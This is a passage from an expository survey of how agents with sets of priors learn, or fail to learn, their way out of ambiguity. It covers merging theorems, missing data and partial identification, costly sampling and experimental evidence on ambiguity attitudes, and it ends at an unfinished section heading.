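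In *Ambiguity aversion under maximum likelihood updating* (2017), Heyen traces this to the way the test favours extreme priors. One agent's set can contain another's before the draw but not afterwards. Suppose a second agent starts with a narrower set, in which each composition has a probability of at least 1/4. After the draw, this agent's probability of black in the ambiguous urn ranges from 0.52 to 0.62, while the first agent's ranges from 0.58 to 0.67. Under the unanimity rule, the first agent prefers the ambiguous urn because its whole range is above 5/9 (about 0.56), but the second agent can't rank the two urns because its range includes 5/9. The first agent began with more ambiguity but reaches a ranking sooner, only because it discarded its moderate priors.

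Any α below 3/4 would prevent the reversal after this single draw. But Heyen proves that for every α above zero, some larger urn and some record produce the same anomaly. To fix this, he proposes that the agent either protect certain priors from rejection and measure the others against them, or stop discarding priors and exclude the most extreme ones from its initial set.

Both repairs work for a fixed urn, but they are less attractive for changing urns. An agent that discards nothing may never settle on a colour for the coin ball. Protecting the natural theory that every urn has two black balls besides the coin ball doesn't help either. If 60 percent of the draws are black, the rival theory with a white coin ball fits equally well, so the agent keeps that theory too.

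### Identical or merely indistinguishable

We can't tell from an agent's interval for a single toss whether more tosses will narrow it. The interval may be 0.4 to 0.6 because all the coins share one unknown chance of heads, or because each coin has its own. Epstein and Seo (2013), in *De Finetti Meets Ellsberg*, call coins indistinguishable if the agent has the same information about each, so that renumbering them changes none of its preferences. Coins are identical if they all have the same chance of heads.

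For an agent with a single prior, the first property implies something very close to the second. Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that if the order of heads and tails never affects the probability of a sequence, the prior is an average of distributions under which the tosses are independent and have the same chance of heads. A Bayesian with no reason to tell the coins apart must therefore act as though certain that they are identical. An agent with a set of priors doesn't have to. Swapping two coins turns one admissible sequence of chances into another, so the set is symmetric even though most of its members are not.

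Epstein and Seo describe choices that tell these agents apart before any toss. Suppose a fair coin decides, after all the tosses, which of two bets counts. If the bets are on heads and on tails for coin 1, the chance of winning is exactly 0.5. If the second bet is instead on tails for coin 2, the chance is (p_1 + 1 − p_2)/2. This is still 0.5 if the coins are identical, but it can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 if each coin has its own chance of heads. Under the unanimity rule, an agent that thinks the coins are identical is indifferent between the two mixtures, while one that thinks they are merely indistinguishable can't rank them. A maxmin agent that thinks they are merely indistinguishable strictly prefers the first mixture.

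There are intermediate cases. Suppose each of many urns holds 100 balls, red or blue. Eighty of them have the same colors in every urn, and the other 20 vary in unknown ways. If 40 of the common balls are red, the chance of red lies between 0.4 and 0.6 in each urn. The agent can learn where such an interval lies, though perhaps not exactly, but it can't learn where the next urn falls within it. For example, a long-run frequency of 0.55 for red fits any number of red common balls from 35 to 55.

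This makes updating difficult, because an interval doesn't give the record a single probability. Epstein and Seo propose that the agent average over the chances in each interval, using weights it chooses, and then apply Bayes' rule to the intervals. Two people who choose different weights may interpret the same record differently. In general, the agent keeps giving weight to every interval that contains the long-run frequency.

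Epstein and Seo also report a theorem that an agent of the kind they model must be an ordinary expected utility maximiser if it treats the experiments symmetrically, ignores possibilities that the evidence has ruled out, and never reverses a ranking that it foresees holding after every possible result. Epstein and Schneider give up the symmetry, and Epstein and Seo weaken the third condition. The unanimity rule with prior-by-prior updating satisfies all three conditions for the changing coins, and avoids the theorem's conclusion because its preferences are incomplete. In this respect, incompleteness has an advantage over maxmin.

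### Beliefs that no test can check

In *A Bayesian Model of Knightian Uncertainty*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2012) explain Knight's distinction differently. They think uncertainty concerns beliefs that no objective test can show to be right or wrong. Their agent has a single prior, and they distinguish this uncertainty from aversion to ambiguity.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. One person gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Unlimited tosses would reveal the coin's chance of heads, but not which person had the better initial belief. A test that never rejects the even belief when it is correct must accept it almost surely with either coin, because the even belief gives weight to both. The second person is therefore also certain that the even belief will pass. If a test using finitely many tosses rejects the even belief at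 most 5 percent of the time when it is correct, it rejects it at most 10 percent of the time with either coin, however many tosses it uses.

Uncertainty of this kind doesn't keep preferences incomplete. If an undecided agent admits both initial beliefs, the beliefs merge as the agent learns the coin's chance from the tosses. They merge because each is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, and the tests fail for the same reason.

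The problem is harder when the coins change. If fair coin flips decide whether each p_m is 0.4 or 0.6, the tosses have exactly the same distribution as those of one fair coin. A test that wrongly rejects a constant fair coin 5 percent of the time will therefore detect the variation only 5 percent of the time, averaged over the possible sequences of p_m. Epstein and Schneider note that no finite sample can distinguish a large class of changing processes from a constant one. So even a record that looks perfectly regular does not prove that the next coin is like the earlier ones.

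A Bayesian might answer that if the variation looks random, the next toss should have a probability of 0.5. This is right if the agent has reason to think something like coin flips selects the chances. An agent with no idea how the selection works can't infer the next chance from the average of the earlier ones without assuming the selection will continue in the same way.

### Learning part of a description

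In Epstein and Schneider's model, the agent decides at the outset which features it can learn. In 2017, Vanessa Kosoy proved a theorem that requires less foresight. She calls a convex set of distributions an incomplete model. One example is the set of all distributions under which every second toss repeats the toss before it and the other tosses are unrestricted.

Kosoy shows that for any countable list of incomplete models, some forecasting method produces forecasts that approach every model on the list that the true process satisfies. The forecaster need not know in advance which models those are. In the example, the method comes to predict the repeated tosses, but the theorem gives no guarantee about the tosses in between. The convergence is in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which is weaker than total variation.

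The method produces a single distribution at each date, so an agent that used only this method would have complete preferences. But the theorem supports only part of that distribution. A more cautious agent could consider every distribution that satisfies the models it has learned. It would then rank bets on the repeated tosses under the unanimity rule, but leave many bets on the other tosses unranked.

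### Ambiguity about one fixed urn

In some models, ambiguity remains even though the environment never changes. *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?* (Zimper, 2011) studies agents whose beliefs are neo-additive capacities. Such an agent only partly trusts its prior P, so it gives a weight of 1 − δ to the expected utility under P and divides the remaining δ between the best and worst possible consequences. Its probability interval for an uncertain event A runs from (1 − δ)P(A) to (1 − δ)P(A) + δ.

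Under the full Bayesian rule, which corresponds to prior-by-prior updating, observing E changes the weight δ to

δ / (δ + (1 − δ)P(E)).

Any particular long record has a very low probability, so this weight approaches 1 as the record grows. With a uniform prior over a coin's bias and δ = 0.1, the interval for the probability of heads is 0.45 to 0.55 before any toss, 0.55 to 0.73 after one head, and 0.005 to 0.998 after seven heads in ten tosses.

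The interval widens because the weight δ can go to any distribution. After any record, the agent's set contains priors that gave much of this weight to exactly that record, and these disagree completely about the next toss. The set with one prior for every string of heads and tails failed to merge for a similar reason. Discarding priors that fit the record badly wouldn't help, because the priors that disagree are the ones that fit it best.

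Zimper finds that ambiguity also increases under two other rules, the optimistic and the pessimistic. If an agent gives weight to both the best and the worst consequence, the value of a bet on the next toss approaches the full prize under the optimistic rule and zero under the pessimistic one. Learning is consistent under a fourth rule, due to Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker, but Zimper points out that this result doesn't apply to agents who still show ambiguity attitudes after one round of updating.

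In *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity*, Zimper and Ma (2016) let the agent select among several priors with a more lenient test than Epstein and Schneider's. The agent keeps a prior if the expected log-likelihood of the record under that prior is close enough to the highest among all the priors. A "stubbornness" parameter γ sets how large the gap may be, and a larger γ leaves more ambiguity in the limit.

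Suppose, for example, that the set contains a prior for every possible bias of a coin, each assigning probability 1 to that bias. The agent keeps a prior if its expected log-likelihood is at most 2 percent further below zero than the highest in the set. If 70 percent of the tosses are heads, the agent keeps the priors for biases between about 0.63 and 0.77, whether there have been 100 tosses or a million. The same priors remain because the permitted shortfall in log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of tosses. With Epstein and Schneider's α, the permitted shortfall stays fixed, so longer records exclude more priors.

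Such a test can also favour the wrong priors. The uniform prior can learn the coin's bias, but its expected log-likelihood is about 1.64 times as negative as the best, because it averages over many biases that fit badly. The agent would drop it and keep a prior that is certain the bias is 0.65 and so can't learn anything.

### The environment or the updating rule

We can look for the source of lasting ambiguity by holding the environment fixed and changing how the agent learns. If each toss uses a different coin, two sequences of chances can be identical for every past toss but differ for the next. They fit the record equally well, so no test of fit can keep one and reject the other. The interval stays at 0.4 to 0.6 under both Epstein and Schneider's test, for any α, and prior-by-prior updating. To narrow it, the agent would need an assumption that connects the coins.

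With one fixed urn, past draws are already connected to future ones, and whether ambiguity lasts depends on the agent's priors and updating rule. Zimper's comparison shows that the choice of rule can determine whether ambiguity grows or disappears. In Zimper and Ma's model, the lenient test can't make ambiguity last by itself, because it only selects from priors the agent already has. If the whole set merges uniformly, so does any selection from it. Ambiguity lasts only if the initial set includes priors under which learning is arbitrarily slow or never happens, and the test doesn't remove them.

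How much ambiguity remains also depends on the agent, since Epstein and Schneider stress that the set of likelihoods is subjective. An agent that expects each administrator to choose between 1.5 and 2.5 black balls on average will end up with an interval 0.2 wide instead of 0.4, and one that expects exactly two on average will have no lasting ambiguity. Their model also doesn't explain why an agent treats some features as learnable and others not. With the changing urns, the agent has a good reason for the distinction, because it knows that the next administrator has no information about the earlier choices. If an agent drawing from a single urn insisted that every draw might have its own chance of black, it would have the same permanent interval without that reason.

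## What if the evidence does not bear on the choice, or the agent stops looking?

The merging theorems that Stewart and Nielsen discuss assume that an agent's information eventually captures every proposition of interest. A record of coin tosses captures every event that depends only on the tosses. But many choices depend on something else, so an agent can have unlimited evidence that bears on only part of the choice, or on none of it. An agent can also stop collecting evidence.

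### Events outside the evidence

Suppose a sealed envelope holds a card that is either red or blue. The agent watches a coin for as long as it likes but never opens the envelope. Let A be the event that the card is red. One of the agent's priors gives A a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.8, and both treat the card as independent of the tosses. For any record E of tosses,

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E) = P(A)P(E) / P(E) = P(A).

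The two probabilities therefore stay at 0.3 and 0.8. A ticket that pays $100 if the card is red remains worth between $30 and $80, so the agent never ranks it against a 50% chance of $100.

This doesn't require any failure of absolute continuity. If the two priors agree about the coin, they agree about which events have probability zero. But the proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem also used the fact that the whole sequence of tosses determines the density φ of one prior with respect to the other. Here φ is 8/3 if the card is red and 2/7 if it is blue, and the tosses reveal neither value. The likelihood ratio φ_n stays at 1. In general, φ_n tends to φ_∞, the expectation of φ given all the data, and the distance between the two opinions tends to

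E_P[ |φ − φ_∞| | all the data ] / 2φ_∞.

This is zero only if the data determine the value of φ. For the card it is 0.5, even though the priors agree on the probability of every event that concerns only the tosses.

### Missing outcomes

More often, the evidence bears on the choice but leaves part of it open. Suppose a clinical trial never learns what happened to 30 percent of its patients, and the treatment succeeded for 60 percent of the others. If q is the success rate among the missing patients, the overall success rate is

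0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3q = 0.42 + 0.3q.

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies between 0.42 and 0.72. Increasing the sample from 1,000 patients to a million reduces the standard error of each end of this range from about 0.015 to about 0.0005, but the range is still 0.30 wide.

Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) gives this bound for any event and any share of missing outcomes. A quantity is partially identified if knowing the exact distribution of the observable data would still only narrow it to a set of values. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes this set as all the values that could have generated the same observable distribution under the researcher's assumptions.

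Stronger assumptions narrow the set of possible success rates. One such assumption is that the success rate among missing patients is between 0.4 and 0.8. Another is that the true rate is the same at two clinics. Suppose the clinics treated equal numbers of patients, one lost track of 10 percent and the other of 50 percent, and each recorded success for 60 percent of the patients it kept track of. The first clinic's data put its rate between 0.54 and 0.64, and the second's between 0.30 and 0.80. A shared rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 0.54 and 0.64. The table shows how an agent would compare a ticket that pays if the treatment works for a randomly chosen patient with a lottery that has a 0.5 chance of the same prize.

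| Assumption | Success rate | Ticket or 0.5 lottery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.42 to 0.72 | no ranking |
| Rate among the missing is 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.54 to 0.66 | ticket |
| Same rate at both clinics | 0.54 to 0.64 | ticket |
| Missing patients are like the others | 0.60 | ticket |

Every assumption that narrows the range produces a ranking, but data on more patients of the same kind would not support the first or the last assumption, because each concerns only people whom nobody observed. The assumption that the clinics had the same rate can at least be tested, since it would have been refuted if the two ranges had not overlapped. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions but make them less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

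### The part of a prior that data cannot revise

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, show how this limits Bayesian learning. A prior has two parts. In the trial, the first part is a belief about what the data can reveal, which is the share of missing patients and the success rate among the others. Call these two numbers together r. The second part is a belief about q, the success rate among the missing, for each possible r. After the data, the probability that q lies in any set B is

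P(q in B | data) = ∫ P(q in B | r) dP(r | data).

The data change the agent's belief about r but never change P(q in B | r), because the data are equally probable under every value of q once r is fixed.

An agent with a single prior therefore ends up with a precise estimate of the success rate that depends on a belief it could never check. If it expects q to be 0.3, its estimate ends at 0.51, and if it expects 0.7, it ends at 0.63. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) explains that the posterior may concentrate on the right set of values while its shape within that set still reflects the prior, even in the limit. An agent that admits both beliefs about q never ranks the ticket against a lottery with a 0.55 chance, although neither of its priors is extreme.

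Giacomini and Kitagawa use one prior for r and allow every possible belief about q given r. They prove that the set of posterior means converges to the identified set with any gaps filled in, which here is the interval from 0.42 to 0.72. The prior for r could also vary, but they treat its influence as a problem only in small samples. Ambiguity about r can fade, as in the merging theorems, while ambiguity about q remains.

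This can leave even basic questions open. After enough data, every posterior gives a probability near 1 that the treatment works for more than 40 percent of patients. But the posterior probabilities that it works for more than half range from 0 to 1, because that depends on whether q is above 0.27. Giacomini and Kitagawa also apply their method to models of monetary policy that restrict the signs of some effects or set others to zero. The 90 percent regions they report for responses are valid whatever the unrevisable belief is, and every one includes zero. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) also proves convergence to an identified set for models of choices among discrete options.

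### Evidence about a different population

A large study may leave ambiguity because it covers a different population from the one the policy targets. In an example from *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026), a policy's effect in the study population is either −2 or 2, and its effect in the target population is known to be within 1 of that. If the study shows an effect of 2, the effect in the target population is between 1 and 3. An agent that admits every value in that range prefers the policy to doing nothing but can't rank it against another policy with a certain effect of 2.

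Better evidence can widen the range of expected effects. Suppose every prior treats the two possible study effects as equally likely and gives the policy an expected effect of 0 in the target population. Before the study, the agent therefore prefers the rival policy, which is worth 2. If a study that is right with probability p then reports an effect of 2, the expected effect in the target population runs from 2p − 1 to 3(2p − 1). With p = 0.75, the range is 0.5 to 1.5, and the agent still prefers the rival. With a perfect study, the range is 1 to 3, and the agent can no longer rank the two policies. The rain ticket's range also widened, but it shrank to a single value once the agent saw the weather, whereas this range remains because nobody observes the effect in the target population.

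Lim concludes that an agent that guards against the worst case can reach different decisions depending on whether it chooses a rule before seeing the data or an act afterwards. Lim argues that choosing afterwards is justified only if the priors let beliefs within each identified set vary independently of one another. The assumption of a zero average effect breaks that condition, because it links what the agent believes after a good result to what it believes after a bad one.

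### Imperfect tests

Sometimes the agent observes only an imperfect sign of what it cares about. For example, a doctor sees a test result, not the illness itself. In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) study such hidden, or latent, variables for agents that start with almost no opinion. One of their cases is the imprecise Dirichlet model, in which the probability that the next patient is ill can initially be anything from 0 to 1.

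If the test is perfect, this range narrows with each patient, as it did with each coin toss. But if the test is wrong 1 percent of the time in each direction, and the agent knows this, the range is still 0 to 1 after 70 positive results in 100. It stays there whatever the results and however many patients take the test.

The set contains priors that initially give illness an arbitrarily small probability t. With perfect tests, a single ill patient proves that the illness rate isn't zero, so even these priors must be revised upward. With imperfect tests, all 70 positives could be errors. Errors alone would be about 10^113 times less likely to produce these results than the best explanation, but a prior with t = 10^−120 favors errors so strongly that the next patient's probability of being ill stays below one in ten million. Piatti and colleagues prove that the same happens with any error rate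 above zero. A test that never gives false positives would raise the lower end of the range after one positive result, but the upper end would stay at 1 unless the test also never missed an illness.

They conclude that near-ignorance is unsuitable for most real problems, since almost every observation has some chance of error. This problem differs from missing outcomes because the agent knows the error rates, and so could learn the illness rate from the long-run frequency of positive results if it started from any single prior in the set. The set as a whole fails to merge for the same reason as the set of all Beta priors: there is no single date by which every prior has been updated to near the true rate. Requiring t to lie between 0.01 and 0.99 would restore learning, but the agent would then begin with an opinion.

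If the agent doesn't know the test's error rates, excluding stubborn priors isn't enough. Suppose the test never misses an illness but gives false positives to an unknown share of healthy people, up to 20 percent. If 70 percent of results are positive in the long run, the illness rate could be anywhere from 62.5 to 70 percent.

### One-off events

Some choices depend on an event that happens only once, such as whether a bridge of a new design survives its first flood. Records of other bridges help only if the agent assumes a connection between those bridges and the new one. Suppose 2 percent of bridges made from the same steel have failed in such floods, as have 20 percent of bridges with similar foundations. Longer records would make each figure more precise, but wouldn't determine which figure applies to the new bridge. An agent that allows for both figures, and everything in between, keeps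 a range of failure probabilities from 0.02 to 0.20.

After the flood, every prior will give the bridge's survival a probability of 0 or 1, as the merging theorems require. But anyone deciding whether to insure the bridge has to choose before the flood, and the theorems don't guarantee that the priors will agree by then.

### Paying for evidence

So far the evidence has been free. In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, Epstein and Ji (2017) let an agent choose how long to study Ellsberg's urns, at a cost, before betting. One urn is known to be half red and half blue. The agent thinks the share of red balls in the other is either ½ + α or ½ − α, and gives the first possibility a range of probabilities, from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2. A larger ε means more ambiguity. A winning bet is worth 1 unit of utility and a losing bet 0.

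While it waits, the agent watches a signal that starts at zero. On average the signal rises at rate α if the unknown urn has more red balls and falls at the same rate if it has more blue ones. Random noise of size σ hides this trend at first. Watching costs c per unit of time. The agent uses maxmin, so it prefers to bet on the known urn before it has watched the signal.

To state the optimal rule, Epstein and Ji define the function

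l(r) = 2 ln(r/(1 − r)) − 1/r + 1/(1 − r),

which rises from 0 at r = ½ without limit as r approaches 1. Let r̂ be the number for which l(r̂) = 2α³/(cσ²). If (1 + ε)/2 is at least r̂, the agent doesn't sample at all and bets on the known urn. Otherwise it samples until the signal reaches z or −z, where

z = (σ²/2α) [ ln((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) + ln(r*/(1 − r*)) ],

and r* solves l(r*) + l((1 + ε)/2) = 4α³/(cσ²). It then bets on red from the unknown urn if the signal is at z, and on blue if it is at −z.

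Ambiguity discourages sampling in two ways. First, the agent focuses on the worst case it considers possible. When the signal leans towards red, it fears that the urn is mostly blue and that the signal will drift back, and when the signal leans towards blue, it fears the reverse. Either way, it expects the signal to be uninformative. Second, an agent with a wide range of probabilities needs a strong signal before it will abandon the known urn, so a short sample is unlikely to change its bet. If the agent samples at all, more ambiguity makes it sample for longer, but with enough ambiguity no sample is worthwhile.

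In their numerical example, c is 0.01, σ is 1 and α is 1/8, and the agent refuses to sample once ε reaches 0.0488. The agent samples for about 0.61 units of time on average both with no ambiguity and at ε = 0.04, but does not sample at all at ε = 0.05. The agent loses little by refusing. Even for an agent without ambiguity, the option to sample is worth only 0.006, because the sample it would take raises the chance of choosing the right colour to just 55 percent.

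The earlier version, *Optimal Learning and Ellsberg's Urns* (2017), compares this agent with two others that each have a single prior, one from each end of the range. The table gives the value of ε at which each agent starts refusing to sample, for the same α and σ.

| Cost per unit of time | Maxmin agent refuses from | Both single-prior agents refuse from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.097 |
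| 0.001 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 0.0001 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Between the two thresholds, the agent with the whole set refuses evidence that the other two agents would buy. The earlier version also claims that refusal can be optimal at an arbitrarily small cost. This is true if ε is close enough to 1, but for any fixed ε below 1, sampling is worthwhile when the cost is low enough.

The agent also never returns to the known urn after sampling. It is certain the unknown urn is biased one way or the other, so it treats a signal near zero as noise and ends up with the beliefs it started with. Epstein and Ji expect this to change if the agent thinks the unknown urn might be evenly balanced.

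### Would an undecided agent pay?

These preferences are complete, so the results don't apply directly to an agent that follows the unanimity rule. Suppose such an agent already holds a bet on the known urn and follows Bewley's inertia assumption. It considers sampling until the signal reaches z or −z and then swapping its bet for one on the colour indicated. This plan treats red and blue alike, so it has the same expected payoff whichever way the urn is biased, and therefore the same payoff under every prior. From Epstein and Ji's formulas for the sampling time and the chance of a correct bet, the gain over keeping the known urn is

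tanh(αz/σ²) · (α − cz/α),

which is positive if z is below α²/c. In the numerical example, this limit is 1.56.

The agent must also be willing to swap after sampling. For that, every updated prior must favour the colour indicated, which requires z > (σ²/2α) ln((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)). Some z meets both conditions as long as ε is below about 0.19. With c = 0.01, the undecided agent therefore prefers sampling to staying put at almost four times the level of ambiguity that the maxmin agent accepts, provided it keeps to the plan once it has begun.

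The two agents differ because Epstein and Ji's agent adds distributions to those its original priors imply, to keep its plans consistent over time. The added distributions follow one prior after some signals and another after others, and they make the agent fear that the signal will always drift back. An undecided agent that judges the plan only by its original priors doesn't have that fear. It still faces the second obstacle, because a wide range of probabilities takes a long sample to overcome. Above 0.19, the sample needed to produce a ranking costs more than the ranking is worth, so the agent keeps its bet on the known urn and its preferences stay incomplete.

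### Options that nobody tries

Evidence may also depend on which option the agent chooses. *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that face the same decision repeatedly and learn only from the results of their own choices. In one example, the agent picks one of two urns each round, wins if the ball drawn from it is green, and never sees what the other urn would have produced.

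Suppose long experience has shown that the first urn wins half the time, and the agent thinks the second wins either 20 or 80 percent of the time. Drawing from the first urn provides no evidence about the second, so if the agent keeps choosing the first, its opinion of the second never changes, and neither does its reason for avoiding it. Battigalli and colleagues call this outcome self-confirming, meaning that the agent's choice is best for the current round given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything the choice lets it observe. They prove that, under their conditions, actions and beliefs converge to such an outcome with probability 1, even if the agent cares about the future.

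Their agent has one prior μ over the possible models and values an action a at

V(a) = f⁻¹( E_μ[ f(payoff of a under the model) ] ),

where f is a concave function if the agent dislikes ambiguity. Take f to be the square root, and let μ give the two possibilities for the second urn equal weight. An agent indifferent to ambiguity would value a draw from the second urn at 0.5, the same as a draw from the first, so any interest in the future would lead it to try the second. With the square root, the second urn is worth only 0.45. The agent then tries it only if it cares enough about later rounds. Battigalli and colleagues argue that ambiguity aversion in this way makes agents more likely to get stuck in what they call "certainty traps". If the agent saw a ball from both urns in every round, whichever it chose, it would learn about the second urn without trying it.

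An undecided agent can get stuck in the same way without disliking ambiguity. Suppose its priors assign a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 to the possibility that the second urn wins 80 percent of the time. The overall chance of winning from that urn then ranges from 0.26 to 0.74, so the agent can't rank the two urns. If the first urn is its status quo, inertia keeps it there, no evidence arrives, and it still can't rank them a thousand rounds later. The unanimity rule alone doesn't have this effect, because an agent that picked at random whenever it had no ranking would soon try the second urn and learn which kind it was.

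Inertia doesn't always prevent a trial, because the agent can also compare whole plans. It could draw from the second urn ten times and stay with it only after at least six wins. Under the prior that puts weight 0.1 on the 80 percent possibility, the agent loses an average of 2.4 wins during the trial, but the chance of finding a better urn makes up for this if at least 88 rounds remain afterwards. The other priors are more favourable, so in that case the agent prefers the plan to staying with the first urn. If the lowest weight is 0.01 and the agent requires seven wins, more than 1,200 rounds must remain. If the set contains priors with arbitrarily small weights on the 80 percent possibility, the agent never tries the second urn, however many rounds remain.

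## What do experiments show about people who learn about ambiguous bets?

Ellsberg told his subjects nothing about the contents of the unknown urn. If ambiguity fades with evidence, people who have watched many draws from an urn like this should treat it almost like one whose contents they know. Researchers who tested this got conflicting results, partly because they measured different things. Most also required subjects to choose between the bets, so they measured how much people dislike ambiguity, not whether people can rank the options.

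### Beliefs and attitudes

One way to measure how a person values an ambiguous bet is to find its matching probability, the known chance of winning the same prize that the person considers equally good. Someone whose matching probability for drawing red from an urn is 0.4 may think red is less likely than not, or may think it has an even chance but dislike not knowing the odds. Seeing draws from the urn could change the person's belief about red, their attitude to ambiguity, or both.

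Abdellaoui, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning under ambiguity: An experimental investigation*, separated subjects' beliefs from their attitudes to ambiguity by asking for their beliefs as well as their matching probabilities. Subjects bet on an event whose probability depended on the unknown proportion of winning chips in an urn, and the researchers varied how many draws subjects saw before betting. Learning moved attitudes towards neutrality, so that subjects treated ambiguous bets more like bets with known odds. In small samples, this change affected preferences about as much as subjects' departures from Bayes' rule did. Those departures may also depend on ambiguity. In a 2016 comparison, subjects updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires when a known random process had filled the urn, but gave new draws too much weight when the urn was ambiguous.

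A bet can lose its ambiguity discount even if the person dislikes ambiguity as much as before. In Battigalli and colleagues' example, which uses a square-root function, the bet is worth 0.444 if the person considers every chance of winning equally likely, although the average chance is 0.5. After 50 wins in 100 draws, the same function values the bet at 0.499, because the chances that remain plausible are close together. For this reason, Abdellaoui and colleagues analysed their data both directly and with a model of this kind, called the smooth ambiguity model. In both analyses, attitudes moved towards neutrality.

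### From dislike to liking

Beliefs also drop out if we find a person's matching probabilities for both colours in the same urn. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity*, measured

aversion = 1 − m(red) − m(black),

where m is the matching probability. Someone who merely thinks red is unlikely might have matching probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, which give an aversion of zero. Someone with 0.4 for both colours has an aversion of 0.2.

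For a maxmin agent, this measure of aversion equals the width of the agent's probability range, because its matching probability for red is its lowest probability of red and its matching probability for black is 1 minus its highest probability of red. In the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2, the measure should therefore fall from 1 before any draw to 0.17 after ten draws and 0.02 after 100.

Klingebiel and Zhu planned for 100 subjects and gave each one eleven covered urns. Every urn held 100 red and black balls in one of eleven proportions, from all black to all red. Subjects saw no draws from one urn and a sample of randomly chosen size from each of the others. They then compared bets on each covered urn with bets on open urns, for a prize of €20. They disliked highly ambiguous urns more than slightly ambiguous ones, as the hypothesis predicted, but many preferred the slightly ambiguous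 urns to known odds.

A narrowing range can't explain that preference by itself. Suppose an agent puts a weight w on its worst case and 1 − w on its best. Its aversion is then

(2w − 1) × (highest probability − lowest probability).

As the range narrows, aversion approaches zero, but it changes sign only if w crosses one half. Subjects who disliked one urn and liked another must therefore have changed their attitude as well as their range, or have valued the sample for some other reason, such as familiarity.

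Ert and Trautmann (2014), in *Sampling Experience Reverses Preferences for Ambiguity*, reported that people who sample an ambiguous option show the opposite of the usual attitude toward ambiguity. Klingebiel and Zhu point out that the study did not separate people's beliefs about their chances of winning from their attitudes toward ambiguity. A sample can make an option look more likely to win, and people may then choose it even if they like ambiguity no more than before.

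### When more draws change little

Klingebiel and Zhu also list studies in which sampling had little or no effect on preferences for ambiguity. They cite two that found no effect, *The Effect of Learning on Ambiguity Attitudes*, by Aurélien Baillon and co-authors, and Bricet's *Preferences for information precision under ambiguity* (2018). They suspect that difficult tasks and biased prior beliefs contributed to the inconclusive results.

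Bricet's subjects compared a bag of 50 blue and 50 red balls with a bag of unknown composition. A correct bet paid €15 and a wrong one €5. Five treatments gave subjects between 0 and 500 draws from the unknown bag. The draws were always half blue and half red, so more draws made the evidence more precise without favouring either colour. Subjects first valued each bet by choosing between it and each of ten sums from €5.50 to €14.50, then chose directly between the bags.

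Most subjects preferred to bet on the known bag for both colours, as in Ellsberg's experiment. Yet they didn't value those bets significantly more than bets on the unknown bag, even when they had seen no draws. The number of draws had no significant effect on how they valued the unknown bag. About a quarter of them preferred one bag when choosing directly but put a higher value on the other.

A maxmin agent with s = 2 and utility proportional to money would value a bet on the unknown bag at €5 with no draws, €7.50 after one blue and one red, and €9.98 after 500 draws. Bricet's subjects showed no such rise, but they hadn't discounted the unknown bag to begin with, so there was no discount for the draws to remove. Bricet suggests that they confidently assumed an even split despite having little or no evidence, and their stated estimates of the bag's contents support this.

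The direct choices are weaker evidence of lasting ambiguity than they may seem. After 500 draws, the maxmin agent would still choose the known bag, though its advantage would be only two cents. An agent that followed the unanimity rule could not rank the bags after any number of balanced draws, because such draws keep the bags nearly tied.

### Violations that survive learning

Nicholls, Romm and Zimper (2015), in *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*, studied 63 students in Johannesburg. Prizes depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 20 red, 20 yellow and 60 blue balls. The students knew only that the urn held 100 balls. They answered 15 pairs of questions with the structure below, shown for prizes of 0, 50 and 100 rand.

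| Option | Red | Yellow | Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A′ | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B′ | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A and B pay the same on red, and so do A′ and B′. Under the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers A to B must therefore also prefer A′ to B′. Of the 63 students, 31 saw a ball drawn after each question, and the other 32 saw none.

The first group clearly learned from the draws. At the end, they estimated on average that 54 percent of the balls were blue, while the other group estimated 36 percent. But they did not violate the principle less often as they learned. Among students who saw no draws, violations fell by about one percentage point per question pair, apparently because these students had thought about similar choices repeatedly. The difference between the groups widened slightly, but not significantly.

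In regressions, the students who saw draws also had an initial violation rate about 13 percentage points higher than the other students', before the draws could have taught them much. Nicholls and colleagues attribute this gap to chance differences in preferences. In both groups, most violations took the form that theorists associate with optimism about ambiguity, whereas researchers usually observe pessimism.

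Such violations can persist when no ambiguity is left. Once a student knows that the urn is 20 percent red, 20 percent yellow and 60 percent blue, all four options are ordinary lotteries, and choosing A and B′ violates the independence axiom for known probabilities. Nicholls and colleagues recognise this. But they note that in other research such violations declined when people experienced the results of their choices, which makes the lack of any decline in their own experiment more surprising. They also admit that a draw between the two questions of a pair could change a student's estimate, so some apparent violations may reflect learning.

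An undecided agent could produce the same record even if its preferences don't violate the principle. Choosing A over B means getting 50 less on yellow and 50 more on blue, and so does choosing A′ over B′. Under the unanimity rule, an agent therefore ranks both pairs the same way or ranks neither. If it ranks neither and picks at random each time, half of its answers will look like violations. Forced choices can't distinguish this agent from one with complete preferences that violate the principle.

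### Paying for draws

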